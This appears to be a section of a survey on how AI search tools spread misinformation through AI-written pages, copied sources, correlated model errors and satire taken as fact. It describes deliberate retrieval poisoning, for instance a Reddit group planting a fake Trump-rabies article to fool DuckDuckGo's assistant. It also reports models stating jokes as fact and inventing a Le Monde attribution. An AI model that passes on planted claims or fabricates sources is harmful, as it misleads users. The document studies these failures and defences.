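In the OECD's database of AI incidents, the entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* has a summary and a rating, both labelled "AI generated". According to the summary, the citations have already spread misinformation, but they are rated only a hazard, on the grounds that nobody has reported any concrete harm. A search tool that retrieved only the summary would pass on the stronger claim.

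### Reranking and correcting the ranker

In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, a language model used as a reranker did best against the misleading pages, but fluent synthetic pages took over its results just as they took over BM25's. The model also has to process every candidate page for every query, which Yu and colleagues consider often impractical for large systems. On the original pages alone, it ranked only slightly better than BM25 (0.625 compared with 0.613, where 1 is perfect). The extra computation therefore makes most sense where people have a motive to mislead.

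It is cheaper to correct the ranker's preference for AI text. Wang and colleagues estimate from 128 examples how much a ranker's score changes with perplexity, call this number β, and remove the effect:

**corrected score = original score − β × perplexity**

Since β is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of less predictable text. The system can calculate each page's perplexity in advance, so the correction adds little work per query. It usually lowered ranking quality by less than two points out of 100, but one ranker fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on a collection about COVID-19. It can also overshoot, and in one test it turned a preference for AI text into a larger preference for human text.

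Huang and colleagues found that AI rewriting shifts the list of numbers representing a passage in a consistent direction, so they subtracted the part of the list that lies in that direction. On five collections, this left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the ranker. They also trained a ranker only on comparisons between passages that people had marked as relevant to some query. Its average bias was about a quarter of the usual bias, but it ranked less well.

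None of these corrections tests whether a page is true. They make the most sense when the choice is between a human original and an AI copy, because the original is more likely to show where its facts came from. If the AI-written page is clearer and cites its sources, a general preference for human text can make the answer worse.

### Using provenance

A search engine could filter AI-generated pages before they enter the index. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging text that is very fluent but names few sources. In their first scenario, a filter that removed all AI pages would have restored variety but discarded the pages that were correct more often.

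Filters also miss pages. A detector that catches 95% of AI-generated pages lets one in 20 through, and a single article was enough to collapse many answers in Druck and Smith's simulations. They add that a person may ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write the article themselves. No detector would flag the prose, because a person wrote it.

The system can tell the answering model who wrote each page instead of removing pages. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this information changed the quality of models' attributions by 3% to 18%, and that models can favour sources with a human author's name. Author labels are therefore useful but easy to exploit, since a content farm can put an invented author on every page. The developer has to pay for a way to check the labels, and models may favour a dishonest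 site over an honest one that admits to using AI.

### Site lists and limits on similar pages

Lists of sites work better for retrieval than for filtering training data, because a change takes effect at the next query. A developer could exclude Grokipedia with a single entry, or allow only medical bodies and journals for questions about drug doses while searching the whole web for recipes. As in training, the lists take staff time and shut out small sites. Many of the sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study received only one citation, so a short approved list would exclude many of them. Such a list would also help least on obscure subjects, where Grokipedia has the most influence.

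A limit on similar pages deals with repetition directly. One common method picks the most relevant page first, then lowers the score of each remaining page according to its similarity to those already chosen. With equal weights:

**new score = ½ × relevance − ½ × similarity to the closest chosen page**

Suppose one remaining page has a relevance of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.95, and another has 0.80 and 0.30. Their new scores are −0.03 and 0.25, so the less relevant but less similar page is chosen next. The calculation takes little computation, but it cannot detect whether two differently worded pages copied the same claim. As Druck and Smith point out, it also helps only if the web contains relevant pages that differ from one another, and similar pages may reflect real agreement.

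Larger passages also made collapse faster and more likely in the Search simulation, perhaps because a long extract from the model's own article contains a complete answer. Using smaller passages is an easy change, but it increases the risk of cutting a sentence off from its context, as happened with the Texas Tribune article on abortion.

These methods suit questions with many good answers, such as which restaurants to try. When a question has one right answer, such as a date, a strong penalty for similarity can rank a page with the wrong date above one with the correct date, because the wrong page is less like the others.

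## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

When a search tool finds ten pages that make the same claim, they may be strong evidence for it or hardly better than a single page, depending on where each page's author got the claim. A reader usually cannot see where that was.

### What ten agreeing pages are worth

Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. A page on the subject affirms the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and otherwise denies it. Each independent page that affirms the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by four.

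A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. One page multiplies those odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or about 31%. Ten independent pages multiply them by 4¹⁰, which is over a million, so the claim becomes almost certain.

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives the exact meaning of "independent" used here. Two pages are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, the content of one gives no further clue to the content of the other. Copying breaks this condition. If nine pages copied the first, they would agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence and the claim's probability stays at 31%.

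Most real cases lie in between. Suppose each of the nine later pages has a 90% chance of copying the first, and its author otherwise investigates independently. If the first page affirms the claim, a later page will also affirm it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the claim is true, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it is false. Each later page therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.98/0.92, or about 1.065. All nine together multiply them by about 1.8, which raises the probability that the claim is true to 44%.

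| Chance that a later page copies the first | Probability of the claim after ten agreeing pages | Equivalent number of independent pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Over 99.99% | 10 |
| 50% | 94% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 44% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 31% | 1 |

A page that disagrees is much more informative than one that agrees, because it cannot be a copy. In the 90% case, a denial from just one of the nine later pages lowers the claim's probability from 44% to about 16%.

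For numerical estimates there is a simple formula, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier statistical work. If m sources are equally precise, and their errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with one another, then

**equivalent number of independent sources = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

This number never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth 2.

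### Finding copies by their mistakes

Two students who give the same right answers may both have studied, but making the same strange mistake suggests that one copied the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned this idea into a method for the web in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Copied rumours were already a problem then. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false story about a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

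The method compares two sources item by item and updates the odds that one copied from the other. Let ε be the chance that a source gets an item wrong by itself, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of items that a copier copies. The last column uses ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings Dong and colleagues chose for their main test.

| The two sources give | The odds of copying are multiplied by | In the main test |
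| --- | --- | --- |
| The same correct value | (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | cn/ε + 1 − c | About 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

It takes about 33 shared correct values to count as much as one shared mistake.

Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which values are wrong, which is what the method is meant to determine. It therefore starts with a vote, looks for copying, discounts the likely copies and votes again, repeating until the results settle. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Two sources copied a third, so a simple vote gets three employers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of these errors, and giving more weight to the more accurate sources corrects the last.

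Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops that gave author lists for 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. Voting was right for 71% of those books, and discounting copies raised this to 83%. The best version, which also considered each shop's accuracy and the similarity of the author lists, reached 89%. Popularity was a poor guide, since a vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time.

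Rating sources for accuracy can backfire if nobody checks for copying. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than a simple vote, because sources that shared the same errors made one another look accurate.

The method needs sources that overlap on many checkable items. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops had at least ten books in common, and two blog posts may share only a couple of facts. Copying sources can also evade it. In another simulation, six sources could impose a false value on 25 other sources if they copied only half their values and filled in the rest at random, while 1,000 sources that only copied one another could not.

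### What AI rewriting does to copy detection

News sites copied one another heavily before ChatGPT. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample left out most of the full archive. Most of the copies came from news agencies, syndication or newspapers with the same owner.

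The researchers found these copies by comparing five-word sequences. This method caught 92% of articles that they had edited as a newspaper might, for example by cutting the agency's name and the last third of the text. They then had three language models rewrite 200 articles each, and the method caught none of the 600 rewrites.

However, a rewrite usually keeps the facts, so Metales and colleagues measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article were missing from an earlier one. They treated the later article as a copy if less than 40% were missing. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and 74% when the model was instructed to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event.

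The test did much worse when journalists had reworded the source. It recognised only 17% of pairs of differently worded articles that drew on the same press release or agency story, since journalists tend to add names and figures that weren't in the source. It also ignores how an article presents the facts, so it counts "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as the same.

The shared-mistake method should detect rewritten copies better than word matching does, since a model told to keep every claim also keeps the false ones. But the method requires extracting comparable claims from ordinary prose, and the rewriting model may add new mistakes that make the copy look independent.

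Even with a good copy detector, it isn't safe to accept a claim just because two "independent" sources report it. If the detector catches each copy with a probability of 92% and its misses are independent, at least one of ten copies gets through 57% of the time and counts as a second source. Publishing more copies increases that chance. In practice, the misses may cluster. When Metales and colleagues generated groups of ten rewrites, at least one escaped in 15% of the groups, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent.

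### Whether models discount copies

Early research on how models weigh evidence looked at single pages. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to questions like whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding a line stating that a passage was about the question made models side with that passage substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone neutral had little effect or made the passage less convincing.

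Schuster and colleagues later found that repetition can reverse models' preference for official sources, and tested whether the cause was the number of sources or the repeated text. When two social media users each posted the same table of facts, the models' preference shifted by 34 points on average. It shifted by 30 points when one user's table appeared twice, but by only 6 when the table appeared once with both users named above it. So the models, none of them from 2026, responded mostly to the repeated text. An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped but often wasn't enough. Further training worked better, and with a prompt about credibility it reduced one small model's bias by up to 79%.

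Metales and colleagues ran a similar test with 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to rely on.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion weights) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
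| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

*Share of false claims that each model accepted as true.*

Ideally, a model would have the same percentage in every column where the reports have one origin, but none came close. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at detecting identical text, but it accepted reworded copies every time. Three copies of a report are worth as much as one, so with the note it should have accepted them about 64% of the time, as it did a single report. Instead, it rejected every claim, including the true ones.

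Removing copies before the model received them worked better than telling the model about them. In a test where the researchers inserted claims into real news articles, phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims that spread through AI rewrites. When it was given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 14%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points because repetition had also led it to accept some of those. The method did not help when two sources agreed to tell the same lie without copying each other's text.

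Newer models can calculate how much evidence related reports provide almost perfectly if the prompt contains the numbers. Shao and colleagues described to models two sources that each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64. When the three reports were exact duplicates, Haiku gave them a weight of 2.9 instead of 1.

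The study also tested an instruction to count each source only once. The instruction improved Haiku's estimates when the reports were duplicates. When reports from the same source were independent, it made the estimates of Haiku, Opus and Sol worse because the models discarded good evidence. Developers should therefore test such an instruction on the model they use. On the real web, nobody can tell the model how often pages copy one another.

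Models may also neglect independence when other cues compete with it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) asked 13 models to choose between conflicting claims. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' track records instead, and always switched sides when the researchers swapped those records. Although Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, swapping the records made no difference to its choices.

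### Different models, same mistakes

Developers often check one model's answer with another model. This works well only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's remaining mistakes.

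Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent and each picked at random among three wrong answers, an answer they agreed on would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong 3.4% of the time. That is still lower than the 10% error rate of one model alone, but about eight times the rate with independent errors.

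Larger groups of models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of the questions in a mixed test. A standard calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together would predict only 0.11%. So pairwise tests can badly underestimate how often every model fails on the same question.

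The same is true of numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models had a correlation of about 0.6 on most of the question sets. By the formula above, 15 such models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

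Choosing models that seem different helps only a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups and found a reduction in identical wrong answers small enough to be chance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models more readily adopt errors they already treat as plausible, so a checking model is weakest against those errors. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that if all the models work from the same limited representation of a problem, no analysis of their outputs can separate a correct consensus from a wrong one. The check has to use outside evidence, such as the original document, a measurement or an eyewitness.

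Shared mistakes between models also weaken the classic test for copying. Dong and colleagues assumed 100 equally likely wrong values. If two models that are both wrong agree 60% of the time without copying, the same formula multiplies the odds of copying by about 7 instead of 400. The 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, so the effect is probably smaller for free text. Still, two AI-written pages may share an odd mistake because similar models wrote them.

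### When an error feeds itself

Whether repetition makes an error more common over time depends on how many new pages models write and how they treat errors in their sources. The following calculation illustrates this and is not a forecast.

Let h be the share of people's new pages on a subject that contain the error, and a the share of all new pages that models write. Models state the error k times as often as their sources do. Then

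new rate = (1 − a) × h + a × k × old rate

The rate settles when the old and new rates are equal:

**settled rate = h × (1 − a) / (1 − a × k)**

Suppose people make the error on 1% of their pages, models write a quarter of new pages, and k is 2. The overall rate rises from 1% to 1.25%, then to 1.375%, and settles at 1.5%. If k is 1, models repeat the error at the rate at which it appears in their sources, and the overall rate stays at 1%. If k is 0.5, the rate falls to about 0.86%.

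| | Models write 25% of new pages | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | Keeps growing |
| k = 2 | 1.5 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

*Settled error rate as a multiple of the human rate.*

When a × k is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until it is so common that the formula no longer applies. A large AI share is therefore dangerous when models amplify errors, but harmless or even helpful when they filter them out. As with the small Wikipedias, the relevant share is the one for the specific subject.

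The calculation assumes that the error is rare, that a and k stay constant, and that models draw evenly on the previous round of pages. It also assumes that people never pick up the error from AI-written pages and that nobody corrects it. People do copy from AI, which would make the result worse, while corrections would make it better.

Nobody has measured k for the web, but the experiment by Metales and colleagues gives a rough idea. In one simulation, about 25% of the claims were false, and each false claim came with ten copies. Of the claims that Llama 3.2 accepted, 41% were false, giving a k of about 1.6. For phi4, 28% were false, giving a k of 1.1, and k was just below 1 for the two Gemini models. When the models saw only one report from each group of copies, k fell to about 1.3 for Llama 3.2 and 0.8 for the others, so phi4 went from slightly increasing the share of false claims to reducing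 it. These values come from a deliberately hostile test, in which false claims had many more copies than most true ones.

Models can also introduce an error that no person has made. If they do so on a share g of their pages, the settled rate becomes ((1 − a) × h + a × g) / (1 − a × k), which is above zero even when h is zero.

### Google updates that never happened

In *The AI Slop Loop*, search-marketing specialist Lily Ray recounts asking the AI search tool Perplexity in 2025 for recent news about her field. Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a major change to how Google ranks pages. No such update had taken place. Perplexity cited two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI search still described the update and its supposed effects.

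Ray's working theory is that an AI model made up the update in one article, and sites that automatically rewrite news then copied it from one another. This is plausible, but she has not traced the chain. Similar models could also have made up the update separately, since Google already had a search feature called "Perspectives" and the name was easy to guess. In either case, the second post added little or no evidence that the update was real.

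In January 2026 Ray published an AI-generated article about another fictitious update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews was presenting the update as real and repeating the pizza detail. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but noted that it did not match Google's official communications. Other sites and news feeds began to spread the story, and Ray deleted the article.

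Ray's article was the only source when AI Overviews first repeated it, so her experiment does not quite show what she argues, that AI search treats repetition as consensus. Removing copies would not have helped. It also did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 93% of false claims after a single report. Later copies still matter because they can keep a story available after its author has deleted the original.

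GPT-5.4, a more capable ChatGPT model, did better on a question about a real update in March 2026. It added the names of two recognised specialists to its searches and limited some searches to one specialist's own pages.

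## Recognising satire, jokes and hoaxes

Some false statements on the web begin as jokes. A satirist invents events and expects readers to notice, and the invention becomes misinformation only when someone repeats it as fact. AI search tools have done this repeatedly, partly because many of the signs that a text is a joke are not in the words the model receives.

### How readers know that a text is a joke

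*WISE* (2025), a paper on satire and fake news, describes satire as writing that uses humour, irony and exaggeration to entertain or criticise. Satire often mimics the language of real news, so it is hard to recognise from style alone. Readers rely on other signs, any of which an AI system can lose.

| Sign | Example | How a system loses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site | The Onion's name at the top of the page | Another site republishes the article, or software passes on a passage without the site's name |
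| A label | "April Fools" below the headline | Someone copies the article before the author adds the label, or the software extracts only the story |
| The date | 1 April | A copy carries a later date |
| Absurdity | Geologists who recommend eating rocks | A summary keeps the claim and drops the comic details around it |
| Shared knowledge | Knowing that a politician is alive | The model never learned the fact, or learned it before something changed |

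The user's question can also lead to a joke. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks a person should eat, so a joke that answers this exact question has few other pages to outrank in search results.

### Rocks, glue and a volcano

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, to everyone in the United States. Within two weeks, people were sharing strange answers. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* lists several. One, that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day, came almost word for word from a 2021 Onion headline. Another, that the CIA uses black highlighters, was an Onion joke from 2005. A third suggested adding non-toxic glue to pizza to keep the cheese on, apparently because someone had written this on Reddit a decade earlier.

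Google's blog post *AI Overviews* explains that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The question was a data void, and the satirical article was one of the few pages that addressed it. A geological software company had republished the article on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that copy. The source therefore appeared under a name that suggested expertise in rocks instead of the name of a famous satirical newspaper. Google attributed the glue answer to "sarcastic or troll-y" forum posts and added that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

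Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It improved detection of nonsensical questions so that they wouldn't trigger an AI Overview, and limited the use of satire and humour. It also restricted the use of user-generated content that could give misleading advice, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some types of query where they hadn't helped. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so it doesn't show how often AI Overviews presented a joke as fact.

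Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, relays a report by The Verge that Google was still recommending glue in June, after the first round of fixes, and was now citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. As with Bing and Bard in 2023, the system had taken the error from a page that existed because of the error. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared.

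AI search can use satire as a source even when there is no data void. GeekWire reported that AI Overviews also used a 2022 story from The Needling, a Seattle site whose slogan, "Seattle's Only Real Fake News", identifies it as satire, for searches about an eruption of Mount Rainier. There is plenty of serious writing about the volcano's eruptions. In the story, geologists promise readers that it will not erupt during their lifetime, except possibly at the very end. The joke is that the eruption would kill them, which is hard to catch by checking facts because the promise is almost true by definition. A summary that left out the exception would falsely reassure people about a dangerous volcano.

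The Needling's founder, Alexa Vaughn, said the story appeared for a few days before someone fixed the problem. She had a similar experience with Meta's AI summaries of Facebook comments. One summary described some commenters on a Needling post as humorous and others as "skeptical about the report's claims", although the post was satire, not a report.

### An April Fools' story that lost its date

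On 1 April 2020 Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran, in Wales, for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He invented the number and a quotation from a resident. According to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, he marked the story as a prank that afternoon. The next day he found that a national news site had used it without permission, and he could not get it removed.

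Five years later, Black searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A website for learner drivers also repeated the claim. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* found a version of the story still online at Yahoo News UK, and signs that the news agency UPI had published one and later removed it.

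Neither account establishes which page Google's system used. If it used a copy, Black's label could not have helped, because he could only edit his own site. The copies had also lost the 1 April date, which could have signalled a joke. The claim also isn't absurd. Cwmbran is a new town with many roundabouts, and journalists had already believed the story without help from AI.

Google's 2024 fixes were poorly suited to this case. Cwmbran Life is a real news site that publishes one invented story a year, so a rule against satirical websites would either let that story through or exclude all the site's real local news.

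### When the author wants the machine to miss the joke

In June 2026 a user asked the search engine DuckDuckGo when Donald Trump had died of rabies. It gave the date as 7 June, and its AI feature, Search Assist, added that Vice President JD Vance had also died of the disease, although both men were alive.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which did not mention Trump. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist writes a brief answer and always links to one or two sources, so these two pages were enough to fill the list. The question also assumed that Trump was dead, so pages about his actual activities matched it poorly.

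The false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 members. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the group's aim as feeding AI models false information to show how readily they present it as fact. Another post in the group claimed that US regulators had ruled that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup.

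Unlike ordinary satirists, who want every reader to get the joke, the members of this group want people to get it and AI systems to miss it, so they remove the signs that software could use. They reply to one another's posts as if everything were true, and some complain about AI models that call the story of Vance's death "satirical misinformation". The difference between a joke and sabotage matters to developers because labels and lists of satirical sites rely on authors being open about what they write, and saboteurs have good reason to hide it.

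The members keep the absurdity because they enjoy it. In the WKNA49 article, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. tells Trump that a bite from Vance would confer "superpowers". A saboteur who was not trying to be funny would leave this out, so the rabies story was easier to recognise than a serious hoax would be.

The article looked like the work of a local broadcaster in West Virginia. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel but gives no evidence. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-generated entry in its incident database, also blames a news channel for spreading the story. So the site's appearance may have misled people, and another AI system, even after the story was known to be false.

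Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, describes such groups as waging a kind of guerrilla warfare, with posts that imitate the first-person accounts AI developers value most. These posts could also affect training, but the links in DuckDuckGo's answer suggest that the result came from retrieval. DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company corrected the result and planned further updates.

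### How well models detect satire

Research on satire detection often tests whole articles, which can make detectors look better than they are. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) mention earlier work in which detectors had learned to recognise particular publications instead of satire. Their own, much harder test uses single sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news, individually labelled by hand, with the names of people, places and organisations removed. The researchers also made versions that mix Romanian with English, German, French or Italian, as many Romanians abroad do.

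The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed satire and false alarms. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing gives about 50.

| Model | Romanian only | Mixed languages | Mixed languages, checked by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, further trained on the task | 78.3 | 77.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 59.6 |
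| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 58.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 59.1 |

Mixing languages greatly reduced the older Gemma model's performance but barely affected the newer models. The stronger GPT-6 models did no better than GPT-5 on the checked sentences. However, these 391 sentences are variants of only 50 originals, so differences of a few points mean little. Asking models to reason step by step helped some of the weaker ones but lowered the newer Gemma's score on the mixed sentences by 1.6 points.

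Many of the errors were factual sentences mistaken for satire. GPT-5 mini made this mistake on 26% to 30% of the factual sentences, depending on how the researchers had mixed the languages, and GPT-6 Luna on almost half. One Romanian model treated colloquial phrases as satire, and reasoning made this worse. The test used single sentences without names, which a person might also struggle to classify. It is still more realistic than it may seem, because search tools also work with passages cut from their pages.

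Models can mistake dry humour for sincerity, and sincerity for dry humour. *Sarc7* (2025) had five models sort remarks into seven types of sarcasm or none. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 misjudged a deadpan remark, they most often called it sincere. When four of the five models misjudged a sincere remark, they most often called it deadpan. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) is a collection of jokes built on false claims. The best of the small, older models tested on it chose the right one of three satire levels 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. These models also had trouble with subtle satire.

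### Knowing it is satire and repeating it anyway

A model can treat a satirical article's contents as real even when its task makes clear that the article is satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models to name the real event or habit that a satirical article mocks and explain how the satire works. About half the answers from four small open models got the lowest possible score for identifying the target, often because the model had restated invented people and events as fact.

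On a scale from 1 to 5, the small models averaged about 2 for the target, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on 100 of the articles. The small models explained the satire better when the prompt asked in steps what the narrator claims, what the author really means, and how the two differ. These steps come from literary theory about unreliable narrators, but the prompt usually worked even better without the literary terms. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the scores. It was stricter than human judges but ranked the answers in a broadly similar order.

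*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would repeat a joke when nobody mentioned satire. It turned stories from sites such as The Onion, France's Le Gorafi and Spain's El Mundo Today into 876 serious-sounding questions. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National won the elections. A model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential plan, and attributed this to Le Monde, which never reported it.

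Instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting such questions, lowering their scores by up to 20%. A short answer leaves little room to explain that the question rests on a joke. This matters for AI search summaries, which are short by design. However, the models had no web pages to read, and the study did not include models that reason before answering.

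Models seem to make little use of sarcasm as a warning in retrieved text. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, had language models rewrite Wikipedia passages sarcastically, then tested older Llama and Mistral models on questions about them. Accuracy changed by at most two points when the sarcastic passages were still true, but fell by 2.5 to 6 points when sarcastic passages with altered facts appeared beside the correct ones. The main results do not include the same false facts in a neutral tone, so they do not show whether the sarcasm helped the models discount them.

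The sarcastic passages were also easy to retrieve. They made up 4.5% of the collection but between 9.7% and 16.2% of the top results. Language models had written these passages, so source bias may be part of the reason.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can recognise satire yet fail to act on that recognition. A direct test would give one model the same satirical page twice, asking once whether it is satire and once for a summary. Le Jeune and colleagues found a similar inconsistency with stereotypes, where models rejected as harmful some of the patterns they had produced in their own stories. The same could plausibly happen with satire, but that result does not show that it does.

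### Jokes from other places

Understanding satire depends on local knowledge, and models have more of this knowledge for some countries than for others. Gupta and colleagues tested four small models on 500 articles from America's The Onion and 500 from Australia's Betoota Advocate. When identifying the kind of narrator, such as one who naively reports something terrible as normal, all four did better on The Onion, by 8 to 28 percentage points.

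This measure is weak, because human judges often disagreed about the narrator too, and each model tended to pick the same type regardless of the article. The models also did slightly better at finding the target of The Onion's jokes. Because there was only one site per country, the difference could come from writing style or choice of subjects instead of culture. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models usually handled English better than French or Spanish in tests of false information.

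### Lists, labels and plausibility checks

The simplest remedy is a list of satirical sites. It takes little effort, rarely mislabels real news and would have flagged The Needling. It misses copies on other sites unless the developer also compares retrieved passages with the listed sites' articles, and even then a rewritten copy could go undetected. The developer should label pages from listed sites rather than remove them, since someone who asks what The Onion wrote about rocks needs the article.

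Publishers could add machine-readable labels. Schema.org, the vocabulary many sites use to describe their pages to search engines, already includes a type called SatiricalArticle. But retrieval software may drop the label, as probably happened with Griffin's fact-check label on the Shannon page.

A label may help little even when it reaches the model. Reichman and colleagues marked sarcastic passages in the prompt and told the models to consider the writer's intent. When the prompt contained altered facts beside the correct ones, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 48.2% for the smaller Llama model but fell from 45.0% to 42.7% for the larger one, and the Mistral models gained about half a percentage point. Perfectly accurate tags helped little more than tags from an imperfect detector. The researchers also rewrote passages in a neutral tone, which helped the Llama models when the sarcastic passages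 were true. Doing this to satire would be risky, because it would remove the tone, one of the few signs of satire that survive in the text.

A plausibility check tests the claim itself. Before answering, a model assesses whether the passage could be meant literally and whether other pages would report the same thing if it were true.

| Case | List of satirical sites | Machine-readable label | Plausibility check |
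| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating rocks | Misses the copy | Works if the copy keeps it | Probably works |
| Glue on pizza | Misses it | Unlikely on a forum comment | Probably works |
| Mount Rainier | Works | Works if the site adds one | Could easily fail |
| Cwmbran | Misses it | Works only on the original | Could easily fail |
| Trump and rabies | Misses it | The authors would not add one | Probably works |

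*Likely result of each remedy, judged from how each error arose.*

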